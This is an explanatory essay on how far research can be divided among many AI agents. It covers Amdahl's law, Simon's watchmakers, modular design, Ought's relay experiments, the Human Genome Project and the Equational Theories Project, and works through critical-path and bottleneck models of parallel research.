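# Can research be split among many AI workers without heavy management?

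## What it would take for research to run in parallel

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a search engine or a laboratory robot. Agents now write software, run machine-learning experiments and prove theorems. Training the underlying model is expensive, but each extra copy costs only the computing power it runs on, so a laboratory that has one AI researcher can have many. If it runs 10,000 agents where it used to employ 100 people, will it make 100 times as much progress, and will it need 100 times as many managers?

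Both answers depend on how far research can be divided into parts that workers can do at the same time, and on how much effort it takes to divide the work and combine the results. Economists have studied this as a question about growth. Computer engineers faced a version of this question in the 1960s, with processors instead of researchers.

### Factories and ideas

Ordinary production is easy to double. In *Paul Romer*, a review of the work for which the economist shared a Nobel prize, Charles Jones (2019) gives the example of a computer factory. A firm can double the factory's output by building an identical one across the street with equivalent workers and materials. Nobody has to reinvent the computer, because the new factory can use the same instructions.

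Economists call a good "rival" if one person's use of it keeps others from using it. Machines and a surgeon's time are rival. A design is nonrival because any number of factories can use it at once. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) illustrates the difference with a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. With a second factory and another 100 workers, the firm can make 200,000 drives a year without more engineering time. If it also doubles the engineering time, and the engineers use it to design a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories produce three times the original storage capacity.

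The extra 10,000 hours pay off in this example only because they went into a better drive. A second team that spent them designing the 20-megabyte drive all over again would have given the firm two copies of one blueprint. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes this the general contrast between research and production: a factory with twice the inputs can always do the same thing twice, whereas two research teams that do the same thing twice have produced little more than one. (Little more, but not nothing, since a repeated experiment can expose a mistake in the original.)

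Romer treated human skill as rival because it is tied to a body. A person who can add cannot be in two places, and training a second person to add takes as much work as training the first. An AI agent's skill is instead stored in a file, which can be copied as easily as a design, so only the computing power that runs each copy is still rival. The number of researchers could therefore grow quickly, but this doesn't make a repeated discovery worth more.

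### Across problems and within a problem

The simplest way to stop 10,000 researchers from repeating one another is to give each of them a different problem. This work is parallel across problems, and the workers don't need to talk to each other. Work is parallel within a problem when many workers share one problem, so they must divide it and combine their results. In September 2026 OpenAI did both within a week. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company first assigned separate groups of agents to different Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. It then moved agents to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, and a group of about 10,000 agents resolved it.

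Agents that each work on a different problem need little management. Someone has to choose the problems and read the results, but one agent's failure does not affect the others. This approach is limited by the supply of problems that are worth solving and small enough for one worker. It also does not produce any particular answer sooner. A laboratory that wants a vaccine against one virus gains nothing from agents working on other viruses. Dividing a single problem among many agents is harder, and most doubts about large numbers of AI researchers concern this case.

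### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued against colleagues who expected the next great advances to come from connecting many processors. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, he estimated that about 40% of the instructions in a typical production run were data-management housekeeping, which seemed to be inherently sequential. Engineers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. On those figures, the whole job could run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors did the rest.

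His paper contains no formula. The one that now bears his name is

S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

where n is the number of workers, p is the share of the work that they can split among themselves, and S(n) is the speed-up, meaning how many times faster n workers finish than one worker alone. It is easy to derive. Call the lone worker's total time 1. The sequential share still takes 1 − p, no matter how many others stand by. The divisible share shrinks from p to p/n. The sum of the two is the new total time, and the speed-up is 1 divided by that sum.

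If 90% of a project can be divided among workers, 1,000 workers take 0.1 + 0.0009 of the original time, a speed-up of about 9.9. Adding more workers shrinks only the second term, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.1, or 10. The table shows the speed-up for other cases.

| Divisible share (p) | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | 10,000 workers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
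| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.91 | 91.0 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 researchers to 10,000 equally able ones would speed up the laboratory's work by only about 9% on a project that is 90% divisible, and tenfold on one that is 99.9% divisible. Even for a fiftyfold speedup, the sequential share of the work would have to be as small as about one part in 10,000.

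More workers and faster workers are therefore not interchangeable, although forecasts often multiply the two. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, giving 900 times the cognitive labour. With p at 90%, the 30 copies bring a speed-up of 7.7. The faster thinking also shortens the sequential steps, so it multiplies this by 30, to about 230. That figure assumes that every sequential step consists of thought. The interviewees expected computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck, and faster thinking does not make a long experiment finish sooner.

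The best-known reply to Amdahl came in 1988 from Sandia National Laboratories, where engineers had run three physical simulations on 1,024 processors. The sequential share of the work was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. The engineers measured 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson's explanation in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* is that hardly anyone runs a problem of fixed size on a bigger machine. People choose a finer grid or more time steps, so the divisible part of the work grows with the machine while the sequential part stays about the same.

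In research, 10,000 agents may not find a given answer 100 times sooner than 100 agents would, but they may still be able to test 100 times as many compounds in the same period. This wider search is very valuable if the right compound is rare and easy to recognise, but nearly worthless if it was already among the first hundred candidates.

The value of p could also change as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests one way to model this, in which a fast-growing population of AI researchers could take the most parallelizable tasks first, leaving newcomers with tasks that are increasingly hard to divide.

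Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the formula on AI agents. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty programming subtasks, assigned in advance, and varied how many of these depended on one another, so that p was about 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2. Speed-up followed the predicted order, with teams gaining most on the highly parallel sets and almost nothing on the highly serial ones. On the parallel sets, teams overall still fell short of Amdahl's bound. The shortfall was mainly among teams running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant shortfall. Five agents working on twenty known subtasks is a much simpler case than a research programme, but the results support treating the formula as a ceiling on the speed-up AI teams can achieve.

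### Three sources of loss

Amdahl's law accounts for only one kind of loss, the waiting that occurs because some steps cannot begin until others have ended. Trammell gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

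Parallel research also loses effort to duplicated work, which is more likely when agents run on the same model because they tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics may have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein.

Dividing work, communicating and combining results also takes time and computation and introduces errors. This coordination overhead can outweigh the whole benefit of a second worker. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports on a study in which two models writing code together performed worse than one alone.

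Reducing duplication takes more coordination. Agents that never communicate will repeat each other's experiments, but if they all report everything to each other, they will spend their time reading reports. No amount of communication removes the waiting when one step needs the result of the step before it.

### Heavy and light management

Management in a human organisation can be measured by counting managers. According to *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay that Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Google has 200,000 employees, of whom 30,000, or about one in seven, are middle managers. AI agents have no job titles unless someone writes them into a prompt, so comparing them with people requires measures that apply to both. Four measures are enough: the layers of hierarchy between the top and the workers, the number of specialised roles, the number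 of messages, and the share of all effort that goes into coordination instead of research.

Management is heavy when a project needs fixed roles, constant messages and several layers of lead agents, which divide a task and assign the parts to others, and when the share of effort spent on coordination rises as agents join. It is light when the project needs at most one lead agent, the agents coordinate mainly through a shared record of tasks, results and failures, and the share of effort spent on coordination stays small as the team grows. The growth of that share matters more than its level in a small team. If every agent talks to every other, 100 agents need 4,950 channels and 10,000 agents need about 50 million. If they all report to one coordinator, the number of channels grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but the coordinator may become a bottleneck.

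A small amount of central direction can save a larger amount of negotiation among agents. In another experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own subtasks. These teams sent more messages, overwrote one another's files, and had more "idle rounds", in which agents communicated but completed nothing. Their median speed-up was 0.88, which is slower than a single agent, compared with 1.36 for teams whose tasks the experimenters had assigned. It helped that the experimenters already had a complete list of the subtasks and their dependencies, which the head of a research project seldom has.

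### Two positions

In his essay, Patel makes the case that AI copies would escape most of what makes large human organisations slow. A firm could copy whole teams that have proved to work well together. Copies of a single mind would not pursue private aims at the firm's expense, and they could exchange internal representations directly instead of using words, with almost no misunderstanding. Patel still imagines nearly total management, made cheap by having copies of the chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every code change. He is describing future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and he gives the picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. Present-day agents mostly send each other text, and each sees only part of what the team is doing.

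The opposing view is that the limits come from research itself. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks, none of which concerns how well the workers cooperate. Trammell's growth model caps the number of researchers a field can use at once. He accepts much of the case for AI copies, which can start from the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He thinks moving from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together, but that the number would still be limited.

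So the two sides disagree less about coordination than about how much work must still be done in sequence once coordination is easy. Perfect communication would also reduce duplicated work, but it would not change 1 − p, the sequential fraction in Amdahl's formula. Nobody has measured how large that fraction is for research in general, or how much of the remaining work splits cleanly. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that teams of agents bring large gains only on tasks that break into subtasks without much shared context. It calls the fraction of such tasks an open problem, but suggests that most economically relevant tasks qualify. The fraction could well be lower for research, since a researcher often finds out what the parts of a problem are only by working on it.

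## How a research problem is divided into separate parts

Whether many people can share a research problem depends on how strongly its parts affect one another. If findings in one part keep changing the work in the others, the workers must either talk constantly or redo work. The theory of how to divide such a problem comes mostly from the study of organisations, software and engineering. Much of it goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on early AI.

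### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) introduces his idea with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each. Tempus's watches hold together only when complete, so if the phone rings while he is working on one, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and makes the watch from ten of the larger ones. When he is interrupted, he loses only the small piece he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus eventually loses his shop.

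Let p be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds one part. His chance of completing an assembly of n parts without interruption is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01, that is about 90% for ten parts and about 0.004% for 1,000. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but nine out of ten attempts succeed. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

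His estimate is a rough one, and an exact calculation gives about half as much. Let E(n) be the average number of parts a watchmaker has to add, counting those he loses, before he has an assembly of n parts. To get there he must first reach n − 1 parts and then add one more, and with probability p that last step sends him back to the start. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p·E(n), which works out to

E(n) = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

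The table compares E(1,000) for Tempus with 111 × E(10) for Hora.

| Chance of interruption per part | Parts Tempus adds per watch | Parts Hora adds per watch | Tempus's work relative to Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | about 2,000 |

If no phone calls interrupt them, Hora does 11% more work than Tempus, because he also has to join the subassemblies. His method helps only because work gets interrupted, and the benefit grows very quickly with the rate of interruption. In research, an interruption could be a colleague leaving or an AI agent reaching the limit of its context window.

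Simon applied the same reasoning to problem solving. A partial result that people can recognise as progress is like a subassembly. His example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500.

The clicks would also let several burglars work in parallel, which Simon does not discuss. A click confirms one dial without any information about the other nine, so ten burglars could take one dial each and finish within 100 turns. With a silent safe, ten burglars could only split the 50 billion billion attempts ten ways.

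Few problems divide as cleanly as the clicking safe. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. His example is an imaginary building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days, it is nearly even throughout the building.

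Simon describes this building with a matrix, a square table whose entries give the rate at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles. If the cubicles of each room are listed together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below a small value ε. Each room behaves almost independently over short periods, while over long periods the rooms affect each other only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen.

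In a research project with this structure, the groups can work separately for a while and then exchange only summaries. The larger ε is, the sooner they have to communicate. Simon observed that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems but are common in nature and in human organisations. A new research problem may or may not be nearly decomposable.

### Hiding decisions

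The walls in Simon's building are already in place, but a team has to decide how to divide its work. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that this choice matters even when the finished product is the same. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing up a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

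The conventional division follows the steps of the process. One module reads the text, another rotates the lines, another sorts them, another prints them, and a master module calls the rest in order. All of them use the same tables in the computer's memory, so each programmer has to know how those tables work. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one decision from the others. For example, only one module deals with how the computer stores the lines. The others can get a particular character in a particular word from it without depending on how it finds that character. If somebody later stores the characters differently, only this module has to change, whereas in the conventional version every module does.

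Parnas called this principle information hiding. It also lets the groups start separate work earlier. Under the conventional division, they must first design the shared tables together, which is a major part of the job. The alternative only requires them to agree on the names, inputs and outputs of some functions. The two finished programs could be identical, but the alternative requires each programmer to know less about everyone else's work.

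Parnas's evidence was modest. A good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, and he compared the ways of dividing it by reasoning about likely changes, without measuring how fast any team worked. He also admitted that his own version had mistakenly specified the order of the rotations, which the other modules did not need to know, and that this ruled out some simpler designs. He noticed the error only in hindsight, even though programmers already understood the problem completely.

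Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark extended these ideas from software to whole industries in their book *Design Rules* (2000). *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, an example drawn from the book, distinguishes between hidden modules, whose designers can make decisions without affecting anyone else's, and visible modules, which contain the "design rules" that all the others must follow. The shape and voltage of a wall socket are design rules. Everyone knows them, so a manufacturer can design a toaster without consulting the power company.

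Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, say that designs are divided into modules to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to prepare for an uncertain future. The last purpose is especially useful in research, where nobody knows which attempt will succeed. Suppose a project has six modules and ten teams work on each. If the design rules guarantee that every version of a module fits every version of the others, the project can choose the best version of each module, so sixty attempts provide a million possible combinations. Without such rules, the same effort might produce only ten complete designs to choose from.

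Baldwin and Clark subtract the cost of creating a modular architecture from the value of the options it offers, so a division that people will use only once may not be worth making. A modular design can also perform worse. For example, a racing car would probably be slow if all its parts had to fit any other car. According to *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), the literature on product design favours modular designs where flexibility and fast innovation matter more than overall performance.

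### A map of who needs what

Engineers often draw a design structure matrix to find out which tasks can run at the same time. The matrix is a square table that lists the same tasks along the side and across the top. In *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*, Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993) use one to record the order of design tasks and the technical links between them, and then look for a better order.

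The matrix below is for an invented research project with five tasks, which tests whether an additive makes batteries last longer. An X means that the task in that row needs something from the task in that column. (Some authors swap the rows and columns, and *Introduction to DSM* notes that both conventions are common.)

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Agree on how to measure ageing | – | | | | |
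| **B.** Make the test batteries | X | – | | | |
| **C.** Write the analysis software | X | | – | | |
| **D.** Charge and discharge the batteries | | X | | – | X |
| **E.** Analyse the results and choose the next test conditions | | | X | X | – |

*Design Structure Matrices Tutorial* describes tasks as parallel, sequential or coupled, and this project contains all three. A and B are sequential, because B cannot start until A is finished. B and C are parallel, because neither needs anything from the other. Once the team has finished A, one group can make batteries while another writes software. D and E are coupled, because the analysis needs test results and the next test needs the analysis. The X above the diagonal, in row D, marks this feedback. The team has to guess the first test conditions, then use each analysis to choose the next ones.

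More workers could help with B and C, and they could test more batteries in each round of D. They could not remove the loop between D and E, but the team could do so by choosing all the test conditions at the start, which would delete the X in row D. The software group would then have until the end of the tests to finish its work. But the team could no longer learn from early results, so it would probably have to test many more conditions to find the useful ones. A laboratory with thousands of cheap workers might well accept that if batteries and test equipment were cheap too.

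The matrix has the same form as Simon's. If the team lists coupled tasks next to each other, their marks form blocks along the diagonal, and each block is a sensible job for one group. This assumes that somebody knows which tasks are coupled.

### Finding the parts during the work

In *Task Partitioning*, the innovation researcher von Hippel (1990) treats dependence between two tasks as the probability that carrying out one to its specification will require related problem-solving in the other. A matrix records only whether one task depends on another.

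He gives the example of two firms that design an aircraft together. If one designs the body and the other the engine, they can do much of their work separately. If one designs the front half of the body and engine and the other designs the back half, almost every decision about the shape affects the other firm, even though the total amount of work is the same. Similarly, it would be absurd to ask two interior decorators to design half a room each, unless they both worked for a hotel chain and followed its standard formula, which leaves no design problems to solve.

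Research has few such formulas, and this is the main objection to the idea that a large workforce can simply divide up a research problem. Car engineers know from earlier models that changing the top of a piston will affect the cylinder head but hardly ever the alternator. Nobody has this experience with a truly new problem. Von Hippel accepts that to predict the pattern of problem-solving in a very novel project, a team would have to predict the unexpected.

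His answer is to divide the work as the project unfolds. Engineers who want to build a faster computer might consider one extremely fast processor or many processors in parallel. The fast processor would raise problems of chip design and manufacture, while the parallel machine would need new software and a new architecture. The team can't sensibly assign either set of problems until it has explored both approaches and chosen one. New subproblems then appear, and the team can divide those too. It doesn't have to get every division right, because a bad division in one area does not necessarily spoil a good one elsewhere.

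This seems plausible, but von Hippel argues from examples and does not measure how much time a better division saves. The firms he interviewed did not appear to consider the issue explicitly. Some divided work by speciality and others by habit. If he is right, a novel project should begin with a few people and grow as its parts become clear, so a laboratory could not make good use of 10,000 agents on the first day.

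### Solving problems in ten-minute shifts

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran a much harsher test of divided work. It was studying "factored cognition", the idea that people or machines can solve a difficult problem by breaking it into small tasks that workers can do without knowing about the whole. Ought hoped that AI systems would eventually work this way, but it used human participants because the AI of the time could not reason well enough.

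In an experiment called Relay, volunteers worked on mathematical programming puzzles in ten-minute shifts. Each volunteer inherited notes and some code, tried to make progress, and passed everything on to a stranger. Ought (2018) reports that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, solving four of them in about 47 hours of total work.

Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, estimate that one of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. Together, the players spent an average of 70 minutes on each puzzle, which is within that range, and solved only a tenth of them. But Ought did not run a controlled comparison. It spread the players across so many puzzles that only 25 received five or more attempts. Some players would also have failed working alone.

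The longest chain had 41 players and still ended with an uncorrected error in a single line of code. The program had become too complex for anyone to understand it and find the error in a ten-minute shift. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole shift reading. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the full puzzle. The need to catch up on other people's work also partly explains Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

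Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which groups of seven to ten people split questions into a tree of subquestions. Most of the questions came from the reading section of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw only one small piece of the problem at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. Ought still thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

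By 2019 Ought had switched from asking people to divide up tasks to asking them to divide up the checking of answers. One reason, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), was that any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree of subquestions. Another was that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. But the trees for checking also grew large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a final answer.

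Ought (2020) describes a later experiment that used film reviews. Experts read a review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes. Other experts added quotes that undermined the argument. Judges evaluated individual steps of the argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Ought accepted a claim only if every step of its argument passed.

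This procedure classified 69% of 49 claims correctly with two levels of argument, 65% with one level, and 55% when judges saw only the claim. Ought chose the best cut-off values for each level separately, after seeing the results. Some other values gave accuracies as low as 55% even with two levels. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

Some errors came from information that was spread over the whole text. One reviewer called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the false claim that they were high-school students. Remarks throughout the review showed that they were immature adults, but no 200-character quote could convey this. In Simon's terms, the parts of the review interacted too strongly for separate judges to work on them.

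These experiments show how inefficient it is to divide a problem among people who share almost no context. They don't set a limit for AI agents, which can read ten pages of notes in seconds and can work for longer than ten minutes. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026) describes a system called Engram, which resembles Relay but lets each worker do more. Each agent reads the whole problem, forms a hypothesis, writes code and runs experiments. When it finishes or has used up its working context, it records its code, its scores and what it has learned for the next agent. This removes most of the work of catching up. However, Engram's agents work one after another, so the system shows how to hand research over but not how to divide it among agents working at the same time.

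### The Human Genome Project

Large human projects help show what makes parallel research possible. The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, had to determine the order of about three billion letters of DNA with machines that could read only several hundred at a time. Twenty centres in six countries shared the work.

Scientists in the Human Genome Project divided the genome first by chromosome and then by clone. Research centres took whole chromosomes or parts of them. The Sanger Centre in Britain, for example, took several, including chromosomes 20 and 22, while a French centre took chromosome 14. A clone was a piece of DNA about 150,000 letters long that the scientists had copied inside bacteria. They mapped where each clone belonged in the genome. A centre could then break a clone into short fragments, read them, and use their overlaps to put them back in order.

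Clones made good modules because a centre assembling one clone could ignore fragments from the rest of the genome, and it could compare the clone's ends with its neighbours on the map. The consortium also agreed on a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters, so a centre could tell when its part was finished. The centres still had to coordinate, and the five largest held weekly conference calls.

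The Human Genome Project spent much of its first decade on mapping, better methods and pilot studies. It then produced most of its draft sequence in about 15 months, ending in 2000.

Celera Genomics, a company founded in 1998, tried to sequence the genome without the map. It broke the whole genome into fragments at once, produced about 27 million readings in nine months, and used software to fit them together. This made the reading even easier to divide, because any machine could read any fragment, but it made the assembly harder. About half of the human genome consists of repeated sequences, so many fragments seemed to fit in more than one place, and the software had to analyze the whole genome together.

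Celera also used data from the public project. Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, who had helped to lead that project, argued in 2002 that Celera's assembly depended on the public map and did not show that the whole-genome method worked by itself for human DNA. The contest did not settle whether it could, but geneticists widely adopted whole-genome methods later, as software and sequencing improved. A better way of combining results can remove the need for people to plan the division of a problem in advance.

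### Twenty-two million questions

The Equational Theories Project depended much less on central direction, partly because its organisers chose a problem that suited a large group. The project studied magmas, which are sets of objects with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two of the objects into one. Some magmas obey laws such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, so the order of the two objects does not matter. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty contributors took the 4,694 simplest laws and worked out, for every pair, whether every magma that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, possible implications. The project started in September 2024 and settled the last of them in April 2025.

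Most of these questions did not need separate answers. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. A single magma that obeys some laws and breaks others can also rule out many implications at once. The contributors needed formal proofs of 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications, less than 3% of the total, and computer programs derived the rest.

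The organisers posted tasks on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where contributors could claim them with a comment. A script ensured that no more than one person held a task at a time. The mathematician Terence Tao had spent a lot of time keeping such a list by hand when he organised an earlier project. The project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the automated method. Contributors wrote their proofs in Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof, so they could build on a stranger's result without having to trust the stranger. Earlier online collaborations in mathematics had relied on human moderators to review and combine contributions, but moderators could not have checked 22 million statements.

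This project partly answers the objection that researchers cannot divide a problem before they understand it. Teams that formalise mathematics usually start with a known proof, break it into smaller statements and hand these out. Here no proof existed, but the organisers had a complete list of questions from the start. Contributors brought their own methods, tried them on many questions, and kept the answers that worked. The organisers did not need to know which methods would solve the questions before dividing them.

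The final questions were much less suited to this kind of division. About two dozen non-implications needed unusual constructions of their own. The hardest took several months to prove and formalise, and several people contributed to its proof, which is just over 4,000 lines of code. More volunteers could have answered the easy questions sooner without finishing the whole project much earlier.

Bolan and colleagues attribute their project's success partly to its modularity. Contributors could work on a few implications with a single technique, without understanding the rest or asking for approval. The simple basic definitions also helped. In Tao's earlier project, by contrast, participants had to spend much of the first few days agreeing on how to express its mathematics in Lean. Even with these advantages, the organisers and early contributors to Bolan and colleagues' project spent a significant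 part of their initial effort on rules, standards and procedures.

### A detector with no independent parts

The builders of the ATLAS detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced a harder problem. ATLAS records particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. It is 46 metres long and 25 metres high, and weighs about 7,000 tonnes. About 3,000 scientists from institutions in roughly 40 countries are involved. On a diagram, the detector divides neatly into layers. An inner detector tracks charged particles, calorimeters around it measure energy, and an outer layer tracks muons, which pass through the other layers. Different groups of institutions built different layers.

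But the layers affected one another in ways such a diagram doesn't show. They had to share limited space, and the same particles had to pass through all of them. Each cable or cooling pipe in the inner detector put more material in front of the calorimeters and made their measurements less accurate. To reduce this material, the designers put the central magnet and one of the calorimeters in the same vacuum vessel, so the groups designing them could not settle their designs separately. The designers also had no earlier detector of this size and energy range whose boundaries they could simply copy.

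The collaboration published its letter of intent in 1992 and recorded its first collisions in 2009. In between, the groups had to negotiate how much space each part could occupy, where its cables would run and when workers would install it, and a central technical team tracked these agreements. The leaders could not simply impose a solution, because much of the money came from national funding agencies through the participating institutions. The collaboration therefore needed committees, formal reviews and several layers of project leaders, which is heavy management whether measured by layers, roles or messages.

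The analysis of its data is far easier to divide. Each collision is a separate event, so computers around the world can process millions of them at the same time. A project can thus need years of negotiation to build its instrument but very little communication to process each event it records.

### What made the divisions work

Many people could work separately on these projects when they knew what their part had to fit and could check it without waiting for the rest. A genome centre had a clone's position on the map and an accuracy standard. A contributor to the Equational Theories Project had an exact statement and a proof checker. ATLAS groups could test pieces of their detectors in particle beams before installation, but they first needed meetings to agree on what each piece should do.

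Dividing the work also took effort beforehand. The genome scientists spent years on their map, and the ATLAS groups spent years negotiating their interfaces. The organisers of the Equational Theories Project had much less to prepare, because other people had already built Lean and its library of mathematics and because the list of laws was easy to generate. Celera avoided much of the preparation, but then faced a more difficult assembly and had help from the public data.

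An AI laboratory would need to make the same effort before it could use thousands of agents on one problem. Its agents could help reduce that effort by trying several ways of dividing the problem at once, if the laboratory could quickly recognise a bad division. On a new problem, though, it may discover that a division is bad only when the finished parts don't fit together.

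## Steps that must wait for earlier steps

Even if a laboratory divides a project well, most of its agents may have to wait. In the battery project from the previous section, nobody can test a battery before somebody has made one. Computer scientists describe such a project with two numbers. The total work, T(1), is the time one worker would need to do everything. The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Its length, T(∞), is the time the project would take with unlimited workers.

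With n equally fast workers, the project takes a time T(n), where

T(n) ≤ T(1)/n + T(∞)

To see why, suppose that no worker stays idle while a task is ready to start. At any moment, either all n workers are busy or some are idle. While all are busy, they complete n hours of work every hour, so this can last for at most T(1)/n hours in total. While some are idle, every ready task already has a worker, so the longest remaining chain gets an hour shorter every hour, and this can last for at most T(∞) hours in total. The project therefore takes at most T(1)/n + T(∞) hours, which is the bound. It also can't take less than T(1)/n or T(∞).

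Take a project with 10,000 agent-hours of work and a critical path of 200 hours.

| Agents | Takes at least | Takes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 hours | 1,200 hours |
| 50 | 200 hours | 400 hours |
| 100 | 200 hours | 300 hours |
| 1,000 | 200 hours | 210 hours |
| 10,000 | 200 hours | 201 hours |

A thousand agents finish within 210 hours, and adding more cannot reduce the time below 200 hours. The thousand agents are idle about 95% of the time, because they have at least 200,000 hours available for 10,000 hours of work. The laboratory could give them other problems while they wait.

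The bound leaves out the time agents spend communicating. It also holds for any pattern of dependence between tasks, whereas Amdahl's law covers only the case of one sequential part and one part that divides perfectly.

### Where the waiting comes from

Some research steps are slow because neural networks learn in sequence. Training makes a long series of small changes to a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and each change starts from the weights that the last one produced. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but Trammell notes that shortening each experiment takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense.

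Living things also take time to grow. Many human cells need about a day to divide in a dish, so a biologist who has edited a single cell must wait about three weeks for a million copies of it. A second laboratory can grow a second batch, but neither batch will be ready sooner.

Clinical trials are slower still. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. Before regulators approve a drug, they normally require a Phase 3 trial, in which doctors test it on a large group of patients. These trials commonly take years, however quickly the drug was found. More hospitals could recruit patients faster, and AI could analyse the results in minutes, but doctors would still have to wait to see what happens to the patients' lungs.

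Sometimes researchers cannot ask a question until they have answered an earlier one. A chemist can't investigate why a compound fails before finding out that it does. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a conceptual paper about when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, argues that money accelerates research less when researchers must solve known sub-problems in order. Slow feedback has a similar effect, because researchers must wait longer for the results that guide their next attempt.

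### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones models what happens to research when AI improves some of its tasks but not others. People do some of the tasks, and machines, which include AI and equipment such as microscopes and centrifuges, do the rest. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as quickly as possible. AI can take over tasks from people, and the machines can become more productive.

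In slightly different notation from his, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

[ m⁻ᵇ · s · (1 − h(1 − a))/a + h(1 − s) ]^(−1/b)

where:

- a is the share of tasks that machines do at the start
- s is the share of spending that goes to machines at the start
- h is the fraction of the original human tasks that people still do afterwards
- m is how many times more productive the machines become
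- b = θ/(θ − 1), where θ measures the strength of the bottlenecks.

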